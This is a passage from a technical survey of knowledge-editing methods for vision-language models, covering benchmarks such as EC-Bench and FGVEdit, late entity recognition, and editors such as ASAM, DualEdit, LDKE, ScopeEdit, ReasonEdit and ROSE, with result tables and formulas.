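| KE | 99.2 | 96.1 | 92.7 | 38.1 |
| SERAC | 99.6 | 75.4 | 92.2 | 48.1 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 66.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |

The unedited model already scores 26.1% for confusion, because teacher forcing gives partial credit. When an edit changes County Tipperary to County Waterford, for example, "County" is correct either way. Even from that baseline, the rise to 97% or 99% is large.

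Wu and colleagues conclude that the edited model still recognizes Jack Webb. In their account, the edit created a false link from Webb's name to the other name, and the model uses that link whenever someone asks who Webb is, with or without a picture.

Another possible explanation is that the model learned to answer "Joseph Cotten" to any question that begins "Who is the actor", which would not require a link between the two men. "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" has nearly the same wording as the question used for the edit, "Who is the actor featured in this image?" Asking about a third actor would distinguish the explanations, but EC-Bench has no such question.

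In the earlier tests for transient blindness, MiniGPT-4 never gave the new name when asked the edit's own question without a picture, after MEND had edited VLKEB entities in it. In EC-Bench, the same model gave the new name 94.2% of the time when a text question included the old name, so the old name does seem to matter. But in the transient blindness tests, nearly any unrelated picture also triggered the new name, so perhaps nearly any actor's name would too.

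Under both explanations, the edit leaves the picture's meaning unchanged, and the other two columns support that more directly. After editing with MEND, LLaVA gave the new name 99.0% of the time, but its scores for old and new binding hardly changed. The model called the man Joseph Cotten but kept answering as if he were Jack Webb.

A fall in the old-binding score is harder to interpret. The old answer is always option A, so a model that tends to choose A scores well, and an edit may lower the score simply by damaging the model. KE lowered this score on MiniGPT-4 from 73.0% to 25.7%, but the model's accuracy on facts about the new subject did not improve.

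### Moving the edit to an earlier layer

Most of these methods edit the last few layers of the language model. Wu and colleagues suspected that this was too late, because the model has already identified who is in the picture by then. They fine-tuned LLaVA at different depths and found that confusion rose with depth, slowly over the first few layers and steeply from the middle onwards.

Fine-tuning layer 5 instead of layer 31, the last one, lowered confusion from 99.1% to 45.1%. The edit still worked on 97.1% of new pictures, and new binding rose from 33.7% to 53.4%. Moving MEND's edits from layers 29–31 to layers 15–17 lowered confusion from 97.2% to 59.7%, but old binding stayed at about 92%. On MiniGPT-4, fine-tuning an earlier layer also reduced confusion, but the edit's success on the original picture dropped from 100% to 82.2%.

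Editing LLaVA at an earlier layer did less general harm. After fine-tuning at layer 5, the model kept 80.5% of its answers to unrelated text questions, compared with 59.3% for layer 31. Confusion may therefore have fallen partly because the edit was milder rather than because it was in the right place. The rise in new binding is better evidence that the location matters, since a milder edit alone should only bring that score back to the unedited level of 40.4%.

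Connector edits can't affect questions without a picture, so they would have the unedited model's confusion score even if they ruined the model's handling of pictures. Their new-binding scores are more useful and vary by model. Editing the vision side added 14 points on LLaVA and nearly 9 on mPLUG-Owl2, but less than 2 on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL.

### Concepts, gestures and possessions

EC-Bench covers only entities, and nobody seems to have tested other kinds of knowledge with its questions. The same failure could easily occur with them. The offside edit changes the meaning of a picture of the substitution signal to "offside". If the edit merely linked the words "substitution" and "offside", a model asked in text about the signal for a substitution might describe a free kick. The model might also still say that a player can come on when it is shown the signal and asked what the team may do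 next.

True corrections carry the same risk. A model that used to call the nadaswaram an oboe could learn to say "nadaswaram" in place of "oboe", and then misname the oboe in a Western orchestra. CulturalBind's text locality questions come from general search queries, so they would probably miss this error. In earlier work on text-only models, fine-tuning on a category's new definition changed hardly any answers about what belonged in it.

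When a user names a blue mug "Otto", the mug has no earlier name to confuse with the new one. The corresponding mistake would be to treat "Otto" as a word for any blue mug.

### Recognition that comes too late

Even an unedited model may recognise something but fail to recall what it knows about it. To answer "Who is the spouse of the person in this picture?", the model must first identify the person and then look up the spouse. *Hopping Too Late* (2024), an earlier study of text-only models, suggested why this can fail. According to the paper, the model resolves the first step in its lower layers and the second in its upper ones. If the first step finishes too late, the model may already have passed the layers that hold the fact it needs for the second. Feeding a later hidden state back into an earlier layer often produced the right answer.

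Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, applied this idea to pictures. They tested each model only on entities it could name from the picture, mostly celebrities. LLaVA-1.5 answered 45.3% of the questions when the text named the entity and 27.6% when only the picture identified it. Qwen2-VL had a much smaller gap, answering 47.6% with the name and 43.3% with only the picture.

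To find out when recognition happens, Cohen and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 on one picture and replaced the hidden states at the image tokens with those from a different picture. When they did this at layer 14 or earlier, the model always named the subject of the second picture. It mostly named the first subject only when they made the swap at about layer 20 of 32 or later. The model therefore takes much of its information about who is in the picture from its middle layers, which leaves few layers for looking up anything about that subject.

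One of Cohen and colleagues' results doesn't fit the idea that late recognition causes the gap. In two versions of a related model, LLaVA-MORE, some entities were recognisable from image states that had passed through fewer than five layers. The gap was slightly larger for these entities than for the others, at 18 points compared with 15 in one version and 18 compared with 17 in the other, when it should have been smaller. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity is available early at the image tokens but still reaches the question tokens late.

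*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 vision-language models with text-only versions of the same models, again using only entities each model had recognised. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. The last column gives the scores with a prompt to reason in words before answering. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Name in text | Picture | Picture, reasoning first |
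|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 30 | 19 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 44 | 28 | 37 |
| Pixtral, 12B | 41 | 36 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 30 | 28 | 43 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 40 | 40 | 46 |

Venhoff and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to read the picture's category from the hidden states at the question tokens. The classifiers did badly until the middle or late layers in the LLaVA models, but did well from the start in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, which are also the models with little or no gap.

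They then tested the cause directly by copying the output of early MLP layers from the text-only model, which had read the name, into LLaVA while it processed the picture. This closed 35% of the gap on average, compared with 16% when the output was copied to a random position. The missing lookup therefore seems to explain a modest part of the problem.

A model that reasons in words before answering can write down the name of the picture's subject and then use it to recall facts. This helped most of the models more with pictures than with text, as expected if they had been missing the name. The smallest LLaVA model did not improve, partly because its answers became less orderly.

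*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) also found the gap for ordinary categories such as beetles and trains, dishes such as baklava, famous landmarks and handwritten digits. Across seven older models, answers were correct 84.7% of the time with the name in text and 42.05% with only the picture. Even adding 17 to a digit was hard when the digit was in a picture. These percentages probably exaggerate the gap, because Ashok and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly when given both the name and the picture, which favours the text version.

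It is less clear how much of the problem remains in current models. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of 500 questions. The model mostly lacked the facts, scoring only 8% and 14% even with the subject's name in the question. With a photo instead of the name, it scored 6% and 11%. It could name the subject of only 35% and 47% of the photos, so failed recognition alone could account for a difference this small.

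### Does late recognition explain CulturalBind?

In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, edits didn't help models answer background questions about a picture. The paper suggests this may be because the models recognize what is pictured too late. Most of its methods edit the second half of the language model, so a new name may appear only after the layers that look up facts.

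Venhoff and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they apply to things a model already recognises. Gemma 3 12B, which is in both studies, recognises those things early and recalls facts about them equally well from pictures and text. A name supplied by a late edit, such as "nadaswaram", will come late in any model, even one that recognises a beetle early.

Editing the connector scored only two to five points higher on these questions than fine-tuning the last layer, even though the connector comes before the whole language model. Even that gain may reflect less damage rather than better access to knowledge. Editing before the language model doesn't guarantee that the concept will be represented in its early layers, because connector training rewards any change to the picture's features that makes the model output "nadaswaram", whether or not those features resemble what the word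 itself would produce.

IKE scored highest on the picture questions for all three models, as it did on related facts in MC-MKE. On Gemma 3 it reached 28.1%, compared with 20.7% for connector edits and 17.4% for fine-tuning the last layer. This fits the idea that a name helps more when it appears in the prompt than when a late layer produces it.

As the paper acknowledges, late recognition can't explain the equally poor results on text-only questions. If someone asks what the nadaswaram's bell looks like without giving a picture, there is nothing to recognise. A more likely reason is that the edit trains the model only to go from a picture to a word, while the question requires it to go from the word to an appearance.

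Gaps in the model's knowledge may explain much of CulturalBind's result too. But MC-MKE used only facts the model already had, so an edit can also change a name without linking the new name to the model's existing knowledge.

A simple test would be to have the edited model write the name of what it sees before answering the background question. If it then did as well as a model given the name in the question, late recognition would be a good explanation for the results on the picture questions.

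### From edited text to generated images

Researchers can test the link from word to appearance directly in models that also generate images. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited such models in text and checked whether the new knowledge appeared in the models' images. After an edit that makes apples blue, for example, they prompted the model for an apple without mentioning a colour. Their benchmark, UniKE, is unrelated to Pan and colleagues' editor of the same name.

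It has 964 edits of attributes (colour, material, shape, size and pattern) and 2,007 edits of relations (affiliation, creator, location and occupation). Gao and colleagues made the edits one after another with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, another editor that changes MLP weights. They used a large vision-language model to judge the images.

The most successful text edits were AlphaEdit's relation edits to the model OmniGen2, which worked 91.9% of the time, but the right relation appeared in only 13.2% of the images. Over all edits, the best result was 77.9% for text and 18.5% for images.

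The text score is less strict than the image score. A text edit passes if the first token of the answer is right, whereas an image has to show the new fact clearly enough for the judge. Some relations are hard to show this way, since a painting rarely shows who made it. Occupations did better because a uniform or a tool is easy to draw.

Some of the gap comes from wording rather than images. When the attribute questions were about the same object in a realistic scene instead of the plain object, text success fell by roughly 70%, although the question still named both the object and the attribute. These edits depend heavily on the wording of the original sentence, and an image prompt also changes that wording.

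Gao and colleagues then had the edited model write out the relevant knowledge before generating the image, and added that text to the prompt. The table shows the effect on PMET's edits. The first three score columns are percentages, and the last two show how far the signal reaching the image generator moves from the unedited model's signal.

| Model | Image correct, direct | Statement correct | Image correct, after statement | Shift, direct | Shift, after statement |
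|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 | 0.018 | 0.154 |
| OmniGen2 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 | 0.031 | 0.064 |

The share of correct images nearly tripled on Ovis-U1 but hardly rose on BLIP3o-4B. On every model, about half the statements were right, so recovering the knowledge in words was only part of the task.

The shift is a measure of direction. All three models have a language model that reads the prompt and passes a signal to a separate image generator. If a is the average signal from the edited model and b the one from the unedited model, the shift is

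$$\Delta(a,b)=1-\frac{a\cdot b}{|a||b|}$$

which is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A direct edit barely turns the signal, even when it is strong enough to change a word in the text. A statement turns it further, and the model with the largest increase also had the largest gain in correct images. With three models, though, that could be a coincidence. A longer prompt would also shift the signal whatever it said, and the study didn't compare the statements with irrelevant text of the same length.

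For Ovis-U1, Gao and colleagues also blame a fixed matrix that compresses the signal from 4,096 numbers to 1,536. Edits made with PMET kept about 35% of their squared size after compression, close to the 37.5% expected for a change in a random direction. But compression weakens an edit only if the rest of the signal shrinks less. That seems doubtful, because the edit's change was about 7.8% of the size of the whole signal before the matrix and 7.7% after it, although the second figure may come from a different editor. On these numbers, the change was already small when it left the language model.

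## Which methods make edits carry over better?

Several recent methods try to make edits carry over to new pictures. Most of their tests use either MMEdit's questions and captions about everyday photographs or VLKEB's entities, where image generality is often already above 90%. That leaves little room to improve it, and the larger gains are usually in locality.

### Training on variants of the edit

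An ordinary edit trains on one picture and one question. ASAM, an add-on for existing editors described in *Beyond Binary Edits* (2026), creates extra training inputs by altering the numbers that represent the picture and the question inside the model. It joins these numbers into one list, z, and looks for a small change δ that makes the new answer y* as unlikely as possible:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(z+\delta),\,y^*\bigr)$$

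Here f is the model, L is the training loss and ε limits the size of the change. ASAM approximates the solution with one gradient step from a random starting point. It makes four variants this way for each edit, to stand in for difficult rewordings and views.

ASAM then takes the hidden states that the original input and its variants produce at the edited layer, scales each to length 1, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how strongly the rows extend in each of several perpendicular directions. If all the rows are identical, only σ₁ is above zero, and the matrix has rank one. The alignment loss pushes the states towards this case:

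$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=-\log\frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}$$

ASAM multiplies this loss by a weight β, set to 10, and adds it to the editor's usual losses for learning the new answer and preserving unrelated answers. With the paper's setting of τ = 4, the alignment loss is 1.61 when the five states are at right angles to one another and 1.19 when they are identical.

Adding ASAM to WISE, which keeps its edits in a copied matrix, raised BLIP-2's generality on MMEdit's questions from 84.8% to 94.0%. This score doesn't separate new pictures from reworded questions. The same combination raised generality by only 0.1 points on MiniGPT-4, and adding ASAM to MEND never raised it by more than 2.3 points.

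With single edits, ASAM hardly affected locality, but BLIP-2 edited with WISE kept only 9% of its answers about unrelated pictures even without ASAM. After 100 consecutive edits, ASAM raised generality from 34.9% to 50.9%, while image locality fell from 7.3% to 3.4%.

The generated variants may not be the main reason for the nine-point gain. A version of ASAM that used only the original sample already scored 92.0%. Raising ε, the size of the change, from 0.00001 to 0.1 changed generality on captions by less than half a point, but the size would probably matter more if the variants worked like new photographs. Slightly changing the representation of one offside photograph is also unlikely to produce the equivalent of a photograph of a different referee, taken from behind the goal in heavy rain.

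### Choosing where to edit

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DualEdit*, found that the tokens for the picture and the tokens for the text affect the answer most at different layers. Their method therefore adds a small trained module, an adapter, for the text at layer 16 of the language model and another for the picture at layer 19. Each adapter replaces the current hidden states h with a mixture of states from the stored edit, hₑ:

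$$\hat h=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(hW_1(h_eW_2)^{\top}\bigr)\,h_eW_3$$

The matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ are trained weights. A gate compares the hidden state at the query's last token with the one at the edit's last token, and turns on both adapters only if the two states are similar enough.

The table shows what each part contributes on BLIP-2, in percent.

| Version | Questions, new picture | Questions, unrelated pictures | Captions, new picture | Captions, unrelated pictures |
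|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text adapter and gate | 97.48 | 99.88 | 80.49 | 98.85 |
| Picture adapter and gate | 95.49 | 99.90 | 93.19 | 100.00 |
| Both adapters, no gate | 98.05 | 72.02 | 96.27 | 92.05 |
| Both adapters and gate | 98.05 | 99.89 | 96.27 | 100.00 |

For questions, editing the picture's representation as well as the text's adds only 0.6 points of image generality. Editing both matters more for captions, where the text adapter alone does rather badly. On the question task, VisEdit, an earlier method that edits only the picture's representation, scored 96.96% on new pictures and 84.90% on unrelated ones, so DualEdit's main advantage over it is in locality.

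The gate doesn't hurt results on new pictures, but the test is probably easy, because MMEdit's unrelated pictures come with different questions and the last token's state reflects the question too. Gu and colleagues measured the same kind of similarity in a harder case, with several questions about one picture. On BLIP-2, the similarity averaged 75.4% for questions that the edit should affect and 67.7% for questions that it shouldn't, which leaves little room to set a threshold between them.

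The paper's own method, LDKE, trains a small network to separate the two groups before comparing them. The average similarities then became 69.7% and 30.0%, and LDKE applies the edit when the similarity is at least 50%. It chooses layers for each edit and uses a network like MEND's to make the change, whereas DualEdit edits text and pictures separately. Choosing the layers takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with more than six minutes for causal tracing.

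With Gemma 3 on VLKEB's entities, LDKE was slightly better than MEND on new pictures (96.5% vs. 95.4%) and clearly better on unrelated ones (99.1% vs. 90.4%). It also raised portability, the use of the new knowledge in a further step, from 37.7% to 45.2%. But after only ten edits in a row, almost nothing worked, because the network that generates the weight changes had been trained on the original weights.

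Neither DualEdit nor LDKE was tested separately on actions, rules or personal facts. MLE, the other method that picks layers for each edit, was tested on actions and made modest gains.

### Editing one thing in a busy picture

The harder questions in Gu and colleagues' tests come from FGVEdit, the benchmark that *Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* introduced with MSCKE. Its 11,112 samples use photographs from VQAv2, a general question-answering collection with several questions per photograph. The first question became the edit, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the others by whether changing the first answer would also change theirs. To find difficult cases, GPT-4o-mini repeated the sorting without the picture, which identified the questions that couldn't be sorted from the text alone.

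The benchmark's main score, specificity, is the average of two numbers:

$$\text{Specificity}=\tfrac12\,(M_{\text{in}}+M_{\text{out}})$$

M_in is the share of related questions that the edited model answers correctly, and M_out is the share of unrelated questions about the same picture whose answers stay the same. MSCKE, which uses both the picture and the question to decide whether an edit applies, scored 61.6% on BLIP-2, compared with 31.9% for SERAC and 24.2% for fine-tuning the language model.

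The improvement is less impressive than it looks because SERAC and fine-tuning had lower specificity than an unedited model would. Such a model changes no answers, so its M_out is 100% and its specificity is at least 50%.

Gu and colleagues reported the two halves separately and added newer models. Scores are in percent.

| Model | Method | Related questions | Unrelated questions, same picture |
|---|---|---|---|
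| BLIP-2 | MSCKE | 53.7 | 69.5 |
| BLIP-2 | MEND | 59.0 | 71.6 |
| BLIP-2 | LDKE | 61.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | MSCKE | 51.0 | 16.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | MEND | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | LDKE | 53.2 | 65.2 |
| InternVL3.5, 8B | MSCKE | 69.0 | 12.1 |
| InternVL3.5, 8B | MEND | 70.9 | 19.8 |
| InternVL3.5, 8B | LDKE | 73.3 | 23.5 |

On InternVL3.5, even LDKE changed more than three quarters of the answers it should have left alone, and its average is below 50%. MSCKE's results on the newer models may be partly due to poor settings, since MSCKE gave the new answer to only 52% of the original questions on Gemma 3 and 68% on InternVL3.5.

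VQAv2's questions probably include some about actions and scene relations, but the results don't separate them. FGVEdit also tests generality only by rewording the question, always with the same picture. It therefore shows whether an edit about a kite affects answers about the person flying it, but not whether the edit works on another photograph of a kite.

### Controlling how far a weight change spreads

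Li and colleagues, who found that more than a quarter of successful edits didn't spread far enough, designed ScopeEdit to control this when it makes the edit. It splits each edit into two weight changes that use separate, perpendicular sets of directions. The local change depends on the question and always applies in full. The shared change depends on the picture and the question together, and ScopeEdit multiplies it by a gate between 0 and 1:

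$$\gamma=\sigma\bigl(b\,[\cos(z_t,z_v)-c]\bigr)\cdot\frac{\min(|z_t|,|z_v|)}{\max(|z_t|,|z_v|)}$$

Here z_t and z_v are compressed versions of the keys that the question and the picture produce at the edited layer, c is a threshold, and b sets how sharply the gate opens. The gate is near 1 if the two keys point the same way and have similar lengths. If one key is twice as long as the other, the gate can't exceed 0.5.

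ScopeEdit also protects earlier edits by shrinking new changes in the directions those edits used. After one edit with a key of length 1, a new change along that key is half as large as it would otherwise be. After nine such edits, it is a tenth as large.

The next table gives results for 100 caption edits to LLaVA-1.5, in percent.

| Version | New picture | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Full ScopeEdit | 86.5 | 91.6 |
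| Shared change always on | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Both changes in the same directions | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| One change instead of two | 78.4 | 90.1 |

Including a shared change raises the score on new pictures by about eight points. Gating that change lowers the score by about three points compared with leaving it ungated, but improves locality by two points. The benefit was much smaller on VLKEB's entities. After 100 edits to LLaVA-1.5, ScopeEdit scored 91.4% on new pictures, compared with 90.5% for M-ORE, an earlier editor for long series of edits, and their locality was almost equal.

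Like ASAM and DualEdit, ScopeEdit has no separate results for gestures or rules. Its gate could handle them poorly, because a question such as "What does this signal mean?" has little in common with the picture of the signal. The gate might therefore stay nearly closed and keep the edit from reaching other pictures. The gate also acts only while ScopeEdit makes the edit. Once the change is in the weights, nothing checks whether a new picture shows offside or a corner, whereas VICE checks every query.

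### Adding reasons to the edit

Qiu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonEdit*, let the user explain a correction in a few factual statements. ReasonEdit leaves the model's weights alone and works in three steps:

1. It stores the correct answer, with the picture and question as the key.
2. It stores each statement separately, with the statement and a crop of the relevant part of the picture as the key. The user can supply the crop, or the vision-language model can find one.
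3. For a new query, it retrieves the five nearest entries and puts their text before the question. If even the nearest entry is too far away, it adds nothing.

Each key combines features from the image encoder with a sentence embedding. Qiu and colleagues found that keys from a single layer grouped inputs mostly by picture or mostly by wording, so they weighted the two parts of the key to balance these tendencies.

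The ReasonEdit experiments use real model errors on two multiple-choice datasets, FVQA and A-OKVQA, which include human explanations. One test asks about a fact from the explanation, using a new picture. Another repeats the original question with a new picture that contains the fact the model had failed to recognise. The results below are percentages for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on A-OKVQA.

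| Method | Similar picture | New picture with the missed fact | Question about the explanation | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11 | 33 | 58 | 100 |
| GRACE | 83 | 69 | 60 | 87 |
| IKE with explanations | 97 | 74 | 70 | 46 |
| ReasonEdit | 97 | 95 | 79 | 91 |

IKE does just as well on similar pictures but changes more than half of the unrelated answers. ReasonEdit's clearest advantage is on new pictures that involve the fact the model missed. Repeating the stored answer doesn't explain the whole result, although a model could pass that way because the test uses the same question and answer as the edit. The same model scored 67% on this test when Qiu and colleagues stored only answers, 78% when they stored only reasons, and 95% when they stored both.

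ReasonEdit's locality isn't always better than that of other methods. On LLaVA-1.5, it kept 86% of unrelated answers on A-OKVQA, while GRACE kept 98%. Adding random irrelevant sentences to the explanations did little harm, although a plausible mistake in a user's explanation might do more.

Storing reasons seems well suited to rules and meanings. For the offside edit, one entry could pair a description of the signal with a crop of the arms and flag, which would leave out the floodlights. Another entry could hold the rule about the restart, so that a question about the restart could retrieve the rule by itself.

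But FVQA and A-OKVQA test general knowledge about everyday pictures, and their explanations are true, whereas the offside edit contradicts what the model has learned. A written description may also do little to help the model recognise the signal, since definitions hardly helped models with the specialised actions in VideoNet. ReasonEdit therefore looks more promising for the rule than for the signal's appearance.

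### Keeping many edits apart

ROSE, by Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, tries to stop later edits from damaging earlier ones. Like WISE, it trains a copy of one matrix and leaves the original as it was. If x is an input from an earlier edit, a new change ΔW should satisfy ΔWx = 0, so that the response to x stays the same. ROSE collects the directions of earlier inputs as the columns of a matrix Q and removes them from each new gradient G:

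$$G\leftarrow\bigl(G-GQQ^{\top}\bigr)\odot M$$

The mask M then limits training to the weights that have already moved furthest from their original values. For a new query, ROSE compares the picture and the question with stored summaries of each edit. It uses the edited copy only if both similarities pass a minimum and either one is very high or the two are close to each other.

This protection requires larger weight changes when pictures look alike. Suppose the keys for an offside picture and a corner picture each have length 1 and their similarity is 0.9. After an edit to offside, an edit to the corner signal can use only the part of its key perpendicular to the offside key. That part has a length of about 0.44, so the weight change has to be about 2.3 times as large to produce the same correction. A second photograph of the offside signal is also only partly protected, because some of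 its key lies outside the stored directions.

Song and colleagues report stable results over 1,000 successive edits on two multimodal benchmarks. These results are evidence against forgetting, but they don't show that a single edit to a gesture, a rule or a user's possessions would carry over to more pictures.

### Editing with several pictures

All these methods make each edit from a single picture. A simpler remedy would be to use several varied pictures of the same thing. The least-squares update gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose an editor uses m pictures of the offside signal that all need the same correction, and λ is close to 0. If the keys of any two of these pictures have similarity r, and a new picture's key has similarity s to each of them, the share of the correction that reaches the new picture is

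$$\frac{ms}{1+(m-1)r}$$

If the similarities r and s are both 0.4 (an invented value), one picture passes on 40% of the correction, five pass on 77%, and ten pass on 87%. Near-duplicates hardly help, since five neighbouring frames from one video, with r = 0.95, would pass on only 42%.

Varied pictures could also reduce the confusion with a corner. Suppose the corner picture has a similarity of 0.9 to the first offside picture, because it shows the same referee, but only 0.2 to the other four. After an edit with all five, the corner receives

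$$\frac{0.9+4\times0.2}{1+4\times0.4}\approx 65\%$$

of the correction, less than the new offside picture's 77%. With the first picture alone, the corner would have received the larger share.

In the closest comparison among the studies above, *Beyond Binary Edits* replaced ASAM's variants with paraphrases retrieved by sentence similarity. Generality on BLIP-2 stayed at 92.0% for questions and rose from 84.1% to 84.9% for captions. This isn't much evidence against using more photographs, because paraphrases contain no new views of the subject.

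Two other results are more encouraging, but they are indirect because neither experiment varied only the number of pictures for one edit. In M2Edit's batches of 500 edits, which contained about ten pictures of each action on average, action edits carried over better than entity edits. In M3Bench, LoRA's edits carried over better to other types of scan after 200 edits in a row.

Yo'LLaVA, which learns each possession from several photos, became much more accurate when its training also included look-alikes. An edit to a gesture may therefore need look-alikes as well as more examples. To test this directly, researchers could edit the same signals with one, three or five photos, with and without pictures of a corner, while keeping the number of training steps the same.
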